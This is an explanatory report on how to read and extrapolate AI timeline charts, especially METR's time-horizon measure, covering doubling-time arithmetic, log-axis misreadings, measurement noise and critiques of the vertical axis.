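# Reading AI timeline charts: how far an extrapolated curve can be trusted

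## What an AI timeline chart shows and how a date is read from it

In debates about artificial intelligence, a timeline is an estimate of how long AI will take to reach some milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some timelines come from surveys of experts or from prediction markets. Others are based on trends in computing power or in the measured performance of AI systems, and these are usually presented to the public as a chart. The chart's author plots past measurements against time, fits a curve to them and extends the curve until it crosses a level that represents the milestone. The date at which the curve crosses that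 level gives the timeline.

Governments may come to base policy on dates read from these charts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their longer timelines once AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, and they list task-length measurements among the indicators to watch. Readers need to know how an author arrived at a date before they can judge how far to trust it.

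### The parts of the chart

The horizontal axis shows calendar time, normally each model's release date in charts of AI models. The vertical axis shows the measured quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model. Each data point represents one model or, in a chart of sales, one quarter or year. The author fits a curve through the points, often by least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. Extending the curve past the last data point is called extrapolation. The threshold is a horizontal line at the level the forecaster takes to mark an event, such as the automation of coding.

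Only the data points are observations. The author chose the shape of the curve and the height of the threshold, and everything to the right of the last point depends on the assumption that the shape will keep fitting new data.

Many charts add a shaded band around the extension, but the band covers only the sources of error included in its calculation. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents change the economics of software, calculates its band by resampling the set of models 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. This captures variation between models but, as the paper notes, leaves out uncertainty about the test tasks.

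### Growth curves and the logarithmic axis

Most AI timeline charts assume exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals. If y₀ is the value today and D the doubling time, the value after a time t is

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/D)

Some authors write the same curve as y₀ × e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. The doubling time is then ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8.

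On an ordinary axis an exponential curve hugs the bottom of the picture and then shoots up. Authors therefore tend to use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1 minute to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula shows the effect:

log y(t) = log y₀ + (log 2 / D) × t

This is the equation of a straight line. Its slope depends only on the doubling time, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

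Two other shapes compete with the exponential. A logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling K:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential with growth rate r. It reaches half the ceiling at time t₀, the inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest. Growth then slows and the curve levels off. On a logarithmic axis, the curve looks like a straight line that bends towards the horizontal.

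Superexponential growth bends the other way, because its doubling time keeps getting shorter. The simplest example is the hyperbola

y(t) = A / (t* − t)

where A is a constant and t* a fixed future date. At any moment the next doubling takes half the time that remains until t*, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinity at t* itself. Other superexponential curves steepen more gently, and some never reach infinity at any finite date.

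### How METR computes a time horizon

The most discussed of these charts comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its vertical axis shows the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

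The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest takes about 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

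Next the researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without human attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

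Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. The researchers counted every run as a success or a failure, and where a task gives a graded score they set the pass mark at human performance. To the results for each model they fitted a logistic curve, which here describes the chance of success as tasks get longer and has nothing to do with growth over time:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

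Here t is the length of the task, and the fitting procedure finds h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3, and they report that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio for o3 is exactly five, the formula gives o3 an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task, a 36% chance for a 220-minute task and a 12% chance for a task of about 18 hours (this report's calculation, not METR's). Success therefore declines gradually with task length, and models complete some tasks much longer than their horizon.

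In the last step, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by least squares. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of two seconds, and the horizon of o3, from April 2025, is nearly twelve doublings longer. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The slope of this line is more certain than the height of any point on it. If the suite's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope hardly changes. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, included the uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. By contrast, a systematic error as large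 as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too, and the reanalysis could not test for this.

METR has since changed its tasks twice. The January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on it, and most of the results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. The second update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came on November 20, 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

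### From the line to a date

Once a chart has a straight line on a logarithmic axis, a reader can work out the crossing date without a ruler:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value)

The logarithm to base 2 counts how many doublings separate the present value from the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at one month of human work, or 167 hours, for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would also be better than them at writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as a new hire does.

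In May 2026, METR's lower bound for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was 16 hours. If that is the present value, a one-month horizon, or 167 hours of work, is 10.4 times as long, which takes 3.4 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, it arrives after about 13.5 months, in June 2027. At seven months, it arrives after about 24 months, in spring 2028. The seven-month figure is for 2019–2025, and the four-month figure is the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's plot. The doubling time depends largely on which years are included in the fit. The table repeats the calculation for the week, month and year of work that *The Customer Is the Builder* uses as thresholds.

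| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if D = 4 months | Wait if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Since the formula counts doublings, a threshold twelve times higher adds only 3.6 of them. An error in the starting value is also counted in doublings, so if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours rather than 16, every wait in the table shrinks by one doubling time. METR added the model to its chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on May 8, 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time, so the worked case starts at the limit of what METR could then reliably measure.

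The present value can also mean either the newest data point or the height of the fitted line. Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days each, they take about 3.7 years, which leads from April 2025 to the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues put their central date later, in mid-2029. A gap like this is expected because o3 was above the long-run trend and an extrapolation starts from the fitted line.

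### Where these charts come from

The oldest kind of AI timeline chart shows computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), plotted how much computation a given sum of money buys and extended the curve to their estimates of the human brain's capacity. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI plotted the computation developers used to train AI models and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

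Ajeya Cotra put more work into the threshold in her 2020 report, "Biological Anchors". She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and compared this with a forecast of how much computation developers could afford each year. The research group Epoch AI later replaced her forecast with a plain extrapolation of past training runs. Its curve crossed the median of her thresholds, about 10^34 arithmetic operations, around August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060. The calculation left out improvements in algorithms, which let developers reach the same performance with less computation.

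METR's chart of March 2025 changed the vertical axis from what goes into AI systems to what they can do, using an idea Ngo proposed in 2023. The next month, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Ramez Naam, a critic of both, observes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that well-known charts of an approaching AI takeoff often build on the same measure as METR's. Indices that merge scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number are also common now, as are charts of AI companies' revenue and users.

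### Projection and forecast

A projection is what follows if the trend holds, while a forecast is what its author expects to happen and so has to include the chance that the trend will not hold. Epoch AI labels its computing curve "projections, not predictions" and adds that the curve does not establish what anyone's best guess should be, all things considered. The crossing dates in *The Customer Is the Builder* are subject to a similar condition.

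The projection by Kwa and colleagues has an 80% interval only about two years wide around mid-2029. They warn that a real forecast would have a larger error, because the interval excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work, which account for most of their uncertainty.

Public statements often mix forecasts and projections. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, that an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems speed up their own improvement) now seems set for 2027. It also quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" marks this as a projection, and a reader can't tell from the quotation alone how likely she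 thinks the outcome is.

A forecast can give a probability instead of a single date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also says laboratories or governments might agree to slow development, which would lengthen his timelines.

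## How readers misread the charts

Readers can misread a projection even when its author has labeled it correctly. Psychologists and economists have tested how people read growth charts, using data on epidemics, sales and inflation. People who follow AI have also left a record of how they read METR's chart.

### Experiments on graph reading

In 1917 the economist Irving Fisher recommended the logarithmic axis, writing, "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." Romano, Sotis and colleagues tested how well the general public understood it in 2020. They showed half of 2,000 US residents the country's COVID-19 death toll on a logarithmic axis, and the other half the same figures on a linear one. When asked whether more people had died in one week or in another, 83.79% of those who saw the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 40.66% of those who saw the logarithmic chart.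 Because a logarithmic axis shows ratios, a week with more deaths can look like a flatter stretch of the curve.

The participants also predicted the death toll a week ahead. The logarithmic group's average prediction was 71,250 and the linear group's was 63,429. The actual toll was 54,256, so they overestimated it by 31% and 17% respectively. The two groups were about equally confident. The logarithmic group was less worried about the epidemic, although it expected more deaths. Romano and colleagues suspect that the flatter curve reassured people, while the axis's much higher maximum raised their guesses.

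The researchers conclude that the media should use linear charts, or at least show both linear and logarithmic ones. The experiment doesn't quite support that. A commenter on their article objected that every question was about change over a single week, which linear charts show best, and that the logarithmic chart had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers replied that they could not rule out a different result with other questions or another chart.

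Researchers at Vilnius University did ask other questions in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023). They gave 99 students of foreign languages or computer science a chart of invented daily COVID-19 case counts for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland, and analyzed the answers of 95. Each student saw only one kind of axis.

| Task | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
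|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which of two countries a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first task, the point was halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis. That position represents about 316, so the right option was 300, but many students chose 500. In the last task, the linear axis misled them because a large outbreak in its early days looks much like a small one. The students also estimated Czech cases on day 10, where the right answer was 640. With the linear axis, the language students guessed 282 on average and the computer scientists 414. With the logarithmic axis, students guessed too high.

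A logarithmic axis seems to help people recognize the pattern of growth but make it harder for them to read amounts. On a chart of time horizons, a dot halfway between the 1-hour and 10-hour marks stands for about 3 hours 10 minutes, but a reader used to linear axes will read it as 5.5 hours.

Despite their mathematical training, the computer scientists did no better than the language students at first, though they were more confident. After two slides of explanation, the computer scientists' score on the first task with the logarithmic axis rose from 35% to 89%, while the language students' score rose only from 50% to 58%. Everyone answered the same questions about the same data twice, and according to the paper, the slides may have worked partly by making people look again more carefully.

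Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka (2025), in *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers*, tested a logarithmic chart with the vertical axis on the right-hand side and the horizontal axis extended over the period to be forecast. People forecast more accurately with it than with a linear or an ordinary logarithmic chart, whatever their skill with graphs. They still had trouble with values midway between two labeled marks, and extra tick marks didn't help. Eye tracking suggested that people had difficulty turning a position into a number, and that inattention was not the main cause. It is therefore safer to calculate a value on an AI chart from the doubling time than to estimate it by eye.

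Readers' forecasts also depend on whether a chart uses bars, lines or points. *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2022) reports four web experiments in which over 4,000 people, asked to advise a company, saw 50 past sales figures and clicked to place the next eight. People who saw bars forecast lower sales than people who saw the same kinds of series as a line or as points, and their forecasts were more erratic. Newspapers and company reports switch between bars and lines without much system, so a reader may expect less growth from a bar chart of revenue than from a line chart of the same data.

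Reimers and Harvey also describe trend damping, which earlier experiments had established. People place their forecasts closer to the last observation than the trend implies, as if they expected the trend to flatten. Psychologists count this as a bias, but researchers in such experiments measure accuracy against the trend itself. Reimers and Harvey, for example, gave bonuses to the people who came closest to the trend line with the random noise removed. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows whether the trend will continue. A reader who mentally flattens an AI curve will guess too low if growth continues and may be right if it slows.

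*Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), tested how people read inflation forecasts in several formats, including a bare line with no error band. The participants were 300 members of the public and 75 experts, including central bank staff and financial journalists. A bare line contains no information about uncertainty, so "can't tell" was the right answer when they were asked how much uncertainty the chart showed. Half of the public gave that answer, and the other half saw little uncertainty. Experts recognized far more often that the information was missing. Both groups rated the bare line the easiest format to understand.

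In a second experiment, 1,600 people saw an inflation forecast either as a bare line or as a fan chart, which has shaded bands around the central line. They then learned that the forecast had been wrong, and saw a new one. At first, the bare line influenced people's expectations slightly more than the fan chart did. After learning of the error, people who had seen the bare line lost more trust in the forecast than those who had seen the fan chart. The fan chart also gave people a more realistic idea of how uncertain inflation is.

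None of these five studies used a chart of AI progress. The findings on logarithmic axes probably carry over best, since METR's chart has one and the axis itself causes the difficulty. The findings on forecasts are a weaker guide because participants had little stake in the invented sales or inflation figures. By contrast, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and investors searching METR's chart for signs of a slowdown, a speed-up, or whatever they already believed.

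### What a time horizon does not mean

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, listed common misinterpretations. He still believed in the core results, but he thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, but readers can mistake it for the time an AI can work alone, since both axes of the chart show time. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. Hours also don't add up across separate jobs. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of a model could share out the problems.

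Readers can just as easily overlook the 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page for specialists, at one point describes a model's horizon as the longest task it can complete, though it later gives the correct procedure. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's data, it always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third and sometimes completed the rest. If its horizon were the longest task it could complete, it would have completed every shorter task and no longer ones.

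An employer therefore can't assume that a task shorter than the horizon is safe to hand over. In the METR note, Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He also says that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because even if the AI needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to sort out. No one can read a 99% horizon off the chart, since Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of length, nearly all of them free of faults.

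Readers also extend the chart to tasks it does not cover. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained about social media posts that applied a result about software tasks to tasks in general. METR's paper does not make that generalization.

### How much one point can tell

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets these intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from its suite and recalculating the estimate. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the estimate for the same model rose to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR changed its suite later that month.

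METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) reports that METR announced a horizon of more than 14 hours in February. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR corrected an error in its calculations on March 3, and by April its figure was about 12 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the result from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

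The intervals widen because METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only with tasks that the model fails, and the suite it used at the time had few long tasks. Even between horizons of one and four hours, where most of the progress of 2025 took place, *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in the original suite.

The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the interval for this one model covers about 15 months of progress (calculated from the endpoints, not a METR figure). The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves fitted to the same test results lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

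Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. All models are tested on the same tasks, so they share some of the error. Kwa therefore considers comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the values for individual models, though he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead.

He still stands by the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months. Lee puts GPT-5's horizon at 5,400 times that of GPT-2, which is more than twelve doublings. A twofold error at either end is one doubling out of twelve, so it changes the slope by only about 8%. But the same error can be larger than the real difference between two models released a few months apart.

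### Taking one new point for a change of trend

Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee thinks this did much to create the impression that AI progress was accelerating, but says nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Specialists were impressed too. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote in February that the software forecasts she had made on January 14 for the whole year already felt much too conservative. She may well have been right, but how far new evidence should move a forecast depends on the width of the interval.

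In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a lower bound of 16 hours. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims made for large language models, wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that panicked posts followed on Twitter. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the graph, meaning that METR could no longer measure the limits of AI. Marcus replied that the chart covers only software tasks and requires only 50% success. He argued that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. He also cited a graph by Naam on which Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

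That last point is good evidence against a sudden break, because a real jump in general ability should also show up on a broad index. The argument from reliability supports less than Marcus wants it to. The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured are 2 to 2.6 doublings below the 50% horizons, so at four months per doubling the 80% line is only eight to ten months behind. Marcus is right that there are no data for 95% or 99% reliability. Wildeford's worry also applies to the 50% line, since METR itself calls values above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

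Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis and explosive on a linear one. A commenter under Marcus's article reverses this, claiming that linear progress looks exponential on a logarithmic axis and that a linear axis would show steady, modest gains. The comment resembles responses in the Vilnius experiment.

A one-time jump and a new slope lead to very different forecast dates. Going from 16 hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 49 months at a doubling time of seven months. A one-time jump worth one doubling shortens the wait to 42 months. If the doubling time halves instead, the wait falls to 24 months.

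In November 2026, METR published a study of progress inside Anthropic, and readers argued over whether it showed a steeper slope or a single jump. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central conclusion was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with the same slope before and after, but he argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out.

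In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) then had an AI model redraw the chart without trend lines, with only public models, and with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair shares an underlying model. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of dots suggests. The case for a new slope is still much stronger here than it was in May, because it rests on several models. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

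### Taking the line for a law

One commenter on the 2025 forum post *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI* calls METR's trend "Barnes' law", after Beth Barnes of METR, and compares its roughly four doublings every two years with the one in Moore's law. Another commenter urges caution, arguing that METR's graph doesn't show a larger step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though experts would say there was one.

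A fitted line summarizes past models, and the growth behind it depends on what people do. Calling the trend a "law" wrongly suggests that the next doubling has to happen. The Indian Express reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope of keeping the curve going, and the past trend would not make up for a cut in that spending.

Marcus calls the assumption that rapid growth will continue the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doubling it until college. He applies this to a chart that shows Anthropic earning $2 trillion in 2030, and he quotes a joke that time horizons will reach 580 times the age of the universe. Literal extrapolation from 16 hours would get there in about 52 doublings, or some 17 years at four months each. Nobody believes that result, so everyone who uses the line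 has some stopping point in mind, even if they never state it.

### Dismissing the line because all growth ends

People who want to dismiss the chart altogether also use the example of the baby. Their slogan is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that this is technically true, but it can't be used to predict when growth will slow. We can tell that a baby's weight must soon stop doubling because we know roughly what an adult weighs, but nobody knows the comparable limit for AI.

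Suppose that time horizons double four more times from 16 hours and then stop growing. The horizon would then be 256 hours, well past the 167-hour work-month that Kwa and colleagues chose as their threshold. Someone who denies that AI will reach that threshold has to argue that growth will end within about three doublings, and give a reason that applies to AI now. Marcus offers possible reasons that can be investigated, such as shortages of energy and chips, or reliance on methods that work for code because a computer can check the answer.

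Other critics reject the chart because of what it measures, and their objections would hold even if growth never slowed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers the tasks too unrealistic and the sample of human testers too small and biased. Naam argues that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than the extrapolations imply.

These posts and articles are only examples of how people read the chart, so they can't show how common each reading is. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found that people often misinterpreted the original plot and attributed this to its complex measures.

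### Questions for a first look

- Do the labels on the vertical axis rise by equal amounts or by equal factors? If by factors, it is safer to read off two values and divide them than to compare heights.
- What does one value mean in a full sentence? For METR's chart the sentence has to include whose hours they are, what kind of task, and the success rate.
- How wide is the interval around the newest point, in doublings, and how many months of progress is that?
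- Does the line keep its slope if one covers the newest point with a thumb?
- Which points did the author leave out or add, and what would the dots suggest with no line through them?
- Where is the last data point, and how many doublings separate it from the date in the headline?
- What would have to happen for growth to stop before the threshold, and is there any sign of it yet?

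## Checking what the vertical axis measures

When a line closely fits the points on a chart, it shows only that the measured quantity rose steadily. Two more things have to be true before a reader can use the line to date the event in the headline. The quantity has to keep its meaning along the whole extension, so that a doubling in 2028 represents the same kind of progress as a doubling in 2024. The quantity also has to track the event, so that AI systems can do the job once the curve reaches the threshold. METR's time-horizon chart is a good case for testing both conditions, because METR publishes much of its data and several critics have examined the axis in detail.

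### Task length as a measure of difficulty

An AI system's ability has no natural unit, but hours of human work are easy to understand. METR's researchers also had a reason to expect task length to matter when they introduced the chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) says that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than carrying out single steps. The researchers found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. They warned in the same post that nobody knew how the rapid rise corresponded to real-world impact, since the models of the time could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant.

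The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI better in some domains than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirm that human time predicts AI success well overall on METR's software tasks. They also note that METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. Mertens and colleagues later found human time to be a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

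They propose five questions for any axis of this kind:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones?
2. Is one number for each AI's ability and one for each task's difficulty enough to describe who succeeds at what?
3. Does the outside scale, here human time, mean the same thing for every task, and did the researchers measure it well?
4. Does the scale predict difficulty?
5. Do equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in difficulty?

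Nguyen and Fithian assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test the last two. Most of METR's other critics dispute the first and third.

### Why one tenfold rise can be easier than another

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. In terms of log-odds, which are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the assumption is

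log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t

where t is the task's length in human time, α the AI's ability and β the difficulty that each doubling of length adds. Nguyen and Fithian took METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and replaced the straight-line term with a flexible one:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and the data determine its shape. The only firm requirement is that it never falls, so longer tasks can't become easier on average. All 26 AIs share the same f, so there is a single conversion from human time to difficulty for AI.

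The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 3-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difficulty is 5.0 at 3 minutes, 5.2 at 30 minutes and 7.2 at 5 hours. An AI with an ability of 5.0 has a horizon of 3 minutes. It needs to improve by only 0.2 to reach 30 minutes, but by another 2.0 to reach 5 hours. Both increases in horizon are tenfold, so they look equally tall on METR's chart.

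Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024, so most of that tenfold rise took place in the flat stretch, where extra minutes added little difficulty. The flat stretch affects recent models much less, and for the strongest AIs the spline and METR's straight line give nearly the same results.

A flexible curve always matches the data it was fitted to at least as well as a rigid one, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested the spline on data left out of the fitting. They divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the formulas to four groups at a time and predicted the results for the fifth. The spline's predictions were better than the straight line's on all twelve measures they used. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference was too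 small to be sure of.

In a second version of their model, the researchers also estimate each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. This method, called item-response theory, comes from educational testing. It accounts for the fact that repeated runs of a task are not independent. If they were, an AI would get the same result on every attempt at a task in about 60% of cases. In METR's data this happens in 83% of cases, so eight attempts at one task provide far less information than eight separate tests.

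The second version also led Nguyen and Fithian to a surprising result. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability α, without converting it into human time, and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own improved time horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on these tasks and labeling it in hours. This gives some support to using the chart's slope, but less to reading "30 minutes" on the axis literally.

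### How a conversion helps to make the curve exponential

The conversion from ability into hours contributes to the chart's exponential shape. If METR's formula holds, setting the chance of success to 50% gives

log₂ (time horizon) = α / β

A steady rise in ability therefore becomes a steady rise in the logarithm of the horizon, and the horizon itself grows exponentially.

In the earlier worked example for o3, where the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.6. An AI with a one-hour horizon completes half of the one-hour tasks. If it improves until it completes about 65% of them, its horizon doubles to two hours. If an AI with a 16-hour horizon improves from 50% to about 65% on 16-hour tasks, its horizon doubles to 32 hours. The same proportional increase in the odds of success therefore adds one hour to the first AI's horizon and 16 hours to the second's (own calculation).

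The growth is still real. People need longer for the tasks that newer models complete, and the horizon calculation doesn't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But the exponential shape depends on a finding about METR's tasks, that difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people need. If difficulty had risen in proportion to that time, the same steady gain in ability would have added a fixed number of hours each year, and the chart would show linear growth.

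The same step is easier to see when forecasters convert a benchmark index into hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam describes a rule of thumb, based on the models METR has tested, that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index rises by 15 points a year, which is a straight line on an ordinary axis, the horizon doubles three times a year and grows by a factor of 512 in three years. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, so a 45-point rise over those three years would take it past a work-year of 2,000 hours. That claim depends on the rule still holding well beyond the tasks it was based on.

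Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, applied a conversion of this kind to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful available models can complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. The longest tasks in the suite METR used until November take about 30 hours, so his estimate is at or beyond the limit of what that suite could confirm.

Gregory Lewis takes the objection much further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which every unit represents the same amount. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property, so a small gain in a benchmark score could reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models correctly, but he thinks a ranking is not enough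 to tell whether progress is speeding up or stalling.

A crossing date also needs more than an order, since it depends on a rate. The spline partly answers Lewis. Within METR's suite, it can show where equal steps in hours stand for unequal steps in difficulty, and a forecaster can correct for that. It can't show this for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why tasks beyond the present range should follow the same line. The next stretch could be unusually flat, in which case horizons would shoot up with little real progress, or unusually steep, in which case they would stall while models kept improving.

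### When models solve nearly all the tasks

If a model completed every task in the suite, any sufficiently long horizon would fit the results, and the best-fitting value would be infinite. Well before that point, the estimate depends on a few failures among the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 to try to keep the suite hard enough for newer models. Four months later, Mythos Preview had reached the limit of the new suite.

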